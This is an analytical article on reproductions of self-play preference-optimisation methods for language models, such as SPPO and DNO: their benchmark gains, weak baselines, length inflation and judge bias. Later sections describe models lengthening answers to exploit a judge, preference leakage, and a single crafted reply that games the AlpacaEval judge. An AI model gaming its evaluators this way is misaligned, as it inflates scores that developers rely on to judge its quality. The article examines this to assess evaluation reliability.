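The SPPO model retrained for *RSPO* came within 0.7 points of the original, which is good evidence that the result can be reproduced. The test wasn't fully independent, because Huizhuo Yuan and Quanquan Gu worked on both SPPO and *RSPO*.

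Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the released models with fresh answers and a newer judge. SPPO still beat its starting model by 16 points for both Mistral and Llama, so the gain didn't depend on the first judge. But switching the judge and regenerating the answers moved SPPO's own scores by about six points, more than most of the differences between methods in these papers. A score copied from one paper into another therefore means little unless the judge matches. On Mistral, S-SPPO beat SPPO's copied score by 2.3 points, but it led by 1.2 points when the same team tested both models under the newer judge.

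They also tested the released models on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. Three rounds of SPPO training on PairRM's preferences had raised Mistral's score from 42.8% to 44.0% and Llama's from 76.4% to 78.2%. DNO and SPIN both lowered GSM8K scores in Rosset and colleagues' experiments.

The most important comparison for SPPO is with repeated DPO, because both methods sample from the current model and train on PairRM's choices. Chen, Zhu and colleagues write that they implemented repeated DPO themselves, but their scores and average answer lengths are identical to those that the *RSPO* group credits to Wu and colleagues, SPPO's inventors. Two separate training runs would not agree that closely. Both papers therefore use results from the same run by Wu and colleagues, which scored 4 points below Snorkel's version of the same recipe.

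That run also looks weak on MT-Bench, where it scored 7.09 in Chen, Zhu and colleagues' table, half a point below both SPPO and Snorkel's model. Part of SPPO's lead over it may therefore come from a poor baseline. The 16-point lead that Zhang and colleagues report for INPO over their own repeated DPO may also come partly from a poor baseline.

SimPO, which uses no self-play and trains on a fixed set of preferences, scores 32.1 on this benchmark with Mistral in the *RSPO* comparison, above SPPO's 28.53. The two methods trained on different preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-play, but it makes SPPO's score harder to attribute to self-play.

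### Rebuilding DNO from its description

In November 2026, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues at the chip-design software company Synopsys published *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, the most thorough outside test of any of these methods. They rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its published description. They found no public code and no earlier independent re-implementation on other base models. The runs date from the second half of 2024, so the models were about two years old at publication.

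They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and followed Rosset and colleagues' three-round recipe, but replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o as teacher and rater. They also made one rule stricter, accepting a one-point rating gap only when the student's answer beat GPT-4o's. The original also accepted that gap between two of the student's own answers. Training used low-rank adaptation, which reduces computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

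They then tested the models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, but used GPT-4o as both opponent and judge, so the scores aren't comparable with those elsewhere. The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates and average length in characters.

| Model | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Llama, length | Mistral, length-controlled | Mistral, raw | Mistral, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
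| Starting model | 31.71 | 35.51 | 2,237 | 6.77 | 5.47 | 1,375 |
| Supervised training, 3 epochs | 33.73 | 35.47 | 2,417 | 5.37 | 4.98 | 1,804 |
| DPO on fixed data | 37.02 | 37.58 | 2,173 | 7.05 | 5.85 | 1,465 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.01 | 43.04 | 3,281 | 9.94 | 10.64 | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.57 | 44.66 | 3,626 | 13.62 | 13.45 | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.32 | 48.26 | 3,786 | 18.44 | 18.53 | 7,506 |
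| Larger model of the same family | 41.40 | 39.94 | 1,873 | 23.09 | 18.76 | 1,464 |

DNO gained 13.6 points with Llama and 11.7 with Mistral, similar to the 11.8 points in Rosset and colleagues' own three-round run. The gain grew with every round, and both models ended far ahead of DPO on fixed data. This suggests that DNO works outside the lab that invented it. The tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama scored above the 70-billion-parameter version, although Tsai and colleagues warn that a comparison under one protocol is not a ranking.

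Results were more mixed against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613. DNO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 49.6% to 70.2%, but DPO on fixed data reached 66.4%, higher than DNO achieved in its first two rounds. Mistral's win rate peaked in the second round and fell slightly in the third.

Tsai and colleagues' SPPO and online DPO runs on Llama reached win rates of 31.3% and 29.9% against GPT-4o, both below the starting model. They tried at most two learning rates for each method and draw no conclusion about either. In the same project, the two learning rates led to win rates 5 to 10 points apart. The runs show how badly a baseline can do when careful researchers have little interest in it. SPPO's answers averaged 2,241 characters and the starting model's 2,237, which suggests that the training barely changed the model.

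The whole pipeline made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half of them to write answers and half to rate them. Three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on a machine with four A100 GPUs.

### Raters with open weights

Tsai and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the rater with a larger open-weight model from the student's family. With Llama 3.1 70B as rater, the small Llama reached 40.1% against GPT-4o. It kept 62% of the original gain against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-4-0613. With Mistral Large as rater, the small Mistral reached 16.3% against GPT-4o, keeping 82% of the original gain. Against GPT-4-0613, it did as well as the version trained with GPT-4o as rater.

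So a developer doesn't need a proprietary model for the rating step. It's unclear whether the whole method needs one, because Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs. Mistral made all its progress in the first round, when its answers grew to 8,264 characters, and then stopped improving.

### Which parts of DNO matter

In a separate set of runs on Llama, Tsai and colleagues removed one part of DNO at a time.

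| Version | Against GPT-4o, length-controlled | Against GPT-4o, raw | Against GPT-4-0613, length-controlled | Against GPT-4-0613, raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.90 | 41.77 | 69.46 | 64.21 | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 36.97 | 40.91 | 55.36 | 66.15 | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always wins, as in SPIN | 35.17 | 41.99 | 50.30 | 66.81 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won | 37.98 | 38.62 | 60.16 | 60.51 | 4,802 |
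| No replay of older pairs | 35.00 | 41.61 | 50.10 | 67.45 | 2,489 |

The length-controlled scores suggest that every part of DNO matters, since each of the four cut-down versions scored 6 to 9 points below full DNO against GPT-4o. The raw scores show almost no benefit, with three of the four versions within a point of full DNO against GPT-4o and the same three ahead of it against GPT-4-0613. Full DNO also wrote the longest answers by a clear margin, so the case for its parts depends on whether the length correction works for answers of 5,000 characters. Tsai and colleagues say they haven't checked this. The version without replay also started from a different model, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Compared with full DNO started from that same model, it scored 9.9 points lower with length control and 3.5 points lower without it.

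Variation between runs is another problem. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once, but three of their Llama runs used nearly the same recipe. The main run scored 45.3, the full version in this table scored 43.9, and a third run, from a test of the rating margin, scored 37.7. The third run used separate code and limited the number of training steps. The 7.6-point spread is about as large as the losses in the table. Raw scores and answer lengths also varied, from 48.3% and 3,786 characters in the main run to 41.8% and 5,324 characters in the full version.

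Changing the number of student answers per prompt made no visible difference by either measure. The model scored 44.9 with one answer instead of five, 46.0 with three and 44.2 with seven. The single-answer run trained on a tenth as many pairs, all of which compared the student's answer with GPT-4o's. The run without GPT-4o's answers, which compared the student's answers only with one another, scored 37.0, the same as DPO on fixed data. If the length correction is right, most of DNO's advantage over ordinary DPO in these runs came from a stronger model's answers, and comparing the student's own answers with one another added little.

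Tsai and colleagues also required increasingly large rating gaps before accepting a pair. Scores stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 as the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. At 32 pairs per update, the smallest set gave around sixty updates over three rounds, yet the model trained on it gained 6.4 points over the starting model. So few updates are unlikely to have taught it much, and the gain seems more likely to come from a quick shift to a style that the judge scores higher.

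It is still unknown whether fresh sampling adds anything to one round of training on GPT-4o's ratings. Tsai and colleagues describe the missing experiment, which would train on the first round's pairs for as long as all three rounds took and compare the results. They also cite Lanchantin and others (2025), who found that refreshing the sampling model every few updates, roughly what DNO does, matched fully online training and clearly beat training on fixed data. This finding supports the self-play procedure whether or not the goal is to find an equilibrium.

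### When the length correction breaks down

All the DNO-trained models wrote longer answers. Mistral's grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, and about 5% of Llama's reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit. GPT-4o's rating instructions included conciseness but set no length limit, and models trained with the DPO loss are known to exploit a preference for length.

The length correction is meant to remove this advantage, and it can when a model writes both short and long answers. When nearly every answer is several times as long as the opponent's, the regression has few comparisons between answers of similar length, so it has to extrapolate.

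The DPO baseline's results suggest that the length correction can go wrong even when answers are of ordinary length. Against GPT-4-0613, the starting Llama won 62.2% of its comparisons and the DPO model won 54.1%, with average answers of 2,237 and 2,173 characters. The correction lowered the starting model's score to 49.6% and raised the DPO model's to 66.4%, which reversed their order and moved the gap by 25 points. This could be legitimate, because models with almost the same average length can still differ in length on individual prompts, but a reader can't tell from the scores alone. For the third-round Mistral model, the correction only changed the score from 18.5% to 18.4%, although its answers were five times as long as the starting model's.

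Win rates at matched lengths, which Tsai and colleagues recommend, would be easier to interpret. Evaluators could also limit every model to the same number of tokens and judge the results.

### Judges that favour their own students

In Tsai and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated every candidate, served as an opponent and judged the final test. GPT-4o wrote the winning answer in 23% to 67% of each round's training pairs. A student trained this way learns to write like GPT-4o, and language models tend to favour writing that resembles their own.

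Dawei Li and others (2026) measured this effect, which they call preference leakage. Tsai and colleagues report that the average leakage score was about 24% when the judge had also generated the student's training data, and about 3% to 9% when the judge and the data generator only belonged to the same model family. If the score is treated as a relative increase in win rate, 24% leakage would raise a true rate of 36.5% to 45.3%, the rate the tuned Llama scored. Most of its 13.6-point gain would then come from the judge's bias. This is only a rough illustration, because Li and others worked in other settings, and Tsai and colleagues say the figure is not a correction for their own results.

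The runs with open-weight raters partly test the idea. When Llama 3.1 70B did the rating, the gain fell from 13.6 to 8.4 points. The 5.2-point drop could come from worse ratings or from less resemblance to GPT-4o, and the experiment can't separate the two because GPT-4o was still the judge.

Rosset and colleagues' own DNO scores have the same weakness, since the training judge was also the test judge. SPPO's scores are more reliable because it used different judges for training and testing, though both could still favor long, tidy answers.

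Xiaosen Zheng and others (2025) wrote a single reply designed to exploit the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0 and gave it to every prompt. It earned a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, while the best models in the papers on self-play reach about 60%. Nobody has shown that a self-play model found such a trick, but training a model over repeated rounds to score well with a judge pushes it toward such tricks. A high AlpacaEval score is therefore weak evidence of quality when the training judge resembles the test judge.

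### A stronger teacher in the second stage

Another explanation for the gains is a mismatch between the models that supply the training data. In a common recipe, a weaker model such as GPT-3.5 writes the demonstrations for supervised training, and a stronger one such as GPT-4 then provides the preferences. Archit Sharma and others (2024) found that this mismatch largely explained the improvements from AI feedback. Supervised training directly on GPT-4's answers beat the full pipelines they studied.

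Tsai and colleagues' experiment has the same mismatch. Their supervised baseline was trained on top-rated UltraFeedback answers written by models from 2023, and this training made Llama worse after ten epochs, at 24.0%. The DNO model's training used answers from GPT-4o. The fair comparison is supervised training on those GPT-4o answers, which they had already collected, one per prompt. They acknowledge that they didn't run it.

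This objection doesn't apply to SPIN, because supervised training and self-play learn from the same GPT-3.5 demonstrations. The near-tie in Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore informative. The objection doesn't apply to SPPO either, because SPPO uses no answers from a stronger model. The *RSPO* group retrained SPPO and reproduced its gain on AlpacaEval.

### Rankings and use by developers

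On the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, as listed by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B trained with SPPO scores 38.8, above Llama 3 70B (34.4) and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (35.3) and just below Claude 3 Opus (40.5). The *RSPO* group reports 50.5 for SPPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, nominally a tie with GPT-4 Turbo. It is hard to believe that these small models were as useful as the large ones.

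Dubois and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.98 with human votes applies to models in general, and it can hold across a whole leaderboard yet fail for the few models trained against a similar judge, like those in question here. A blind vote by people between each released SPPO model and its starting model would settle the matter. Wu and colleagues, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, and the *RSPO* group all relied on automated judges and benchmarks instead, and Tsai and colleagues did no human study either.

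Researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Alibaba and Morgan Stanley have proposed or refined these methods, and Synopsys staff spent months on DNO. But all these papers describe experiments on small open models, and none reports a product trained this way. That is weak evidence about what developers do in private, because the largest companies publish little about how they train their models.

Counting users of self-play methods is also difficult because the practical versions closely resemble repeated DPO. A developer who regularly samples answers from the latest model, has a judge compare them and runs DPO again is close to playing the preference game, perhaps without having heard of it.
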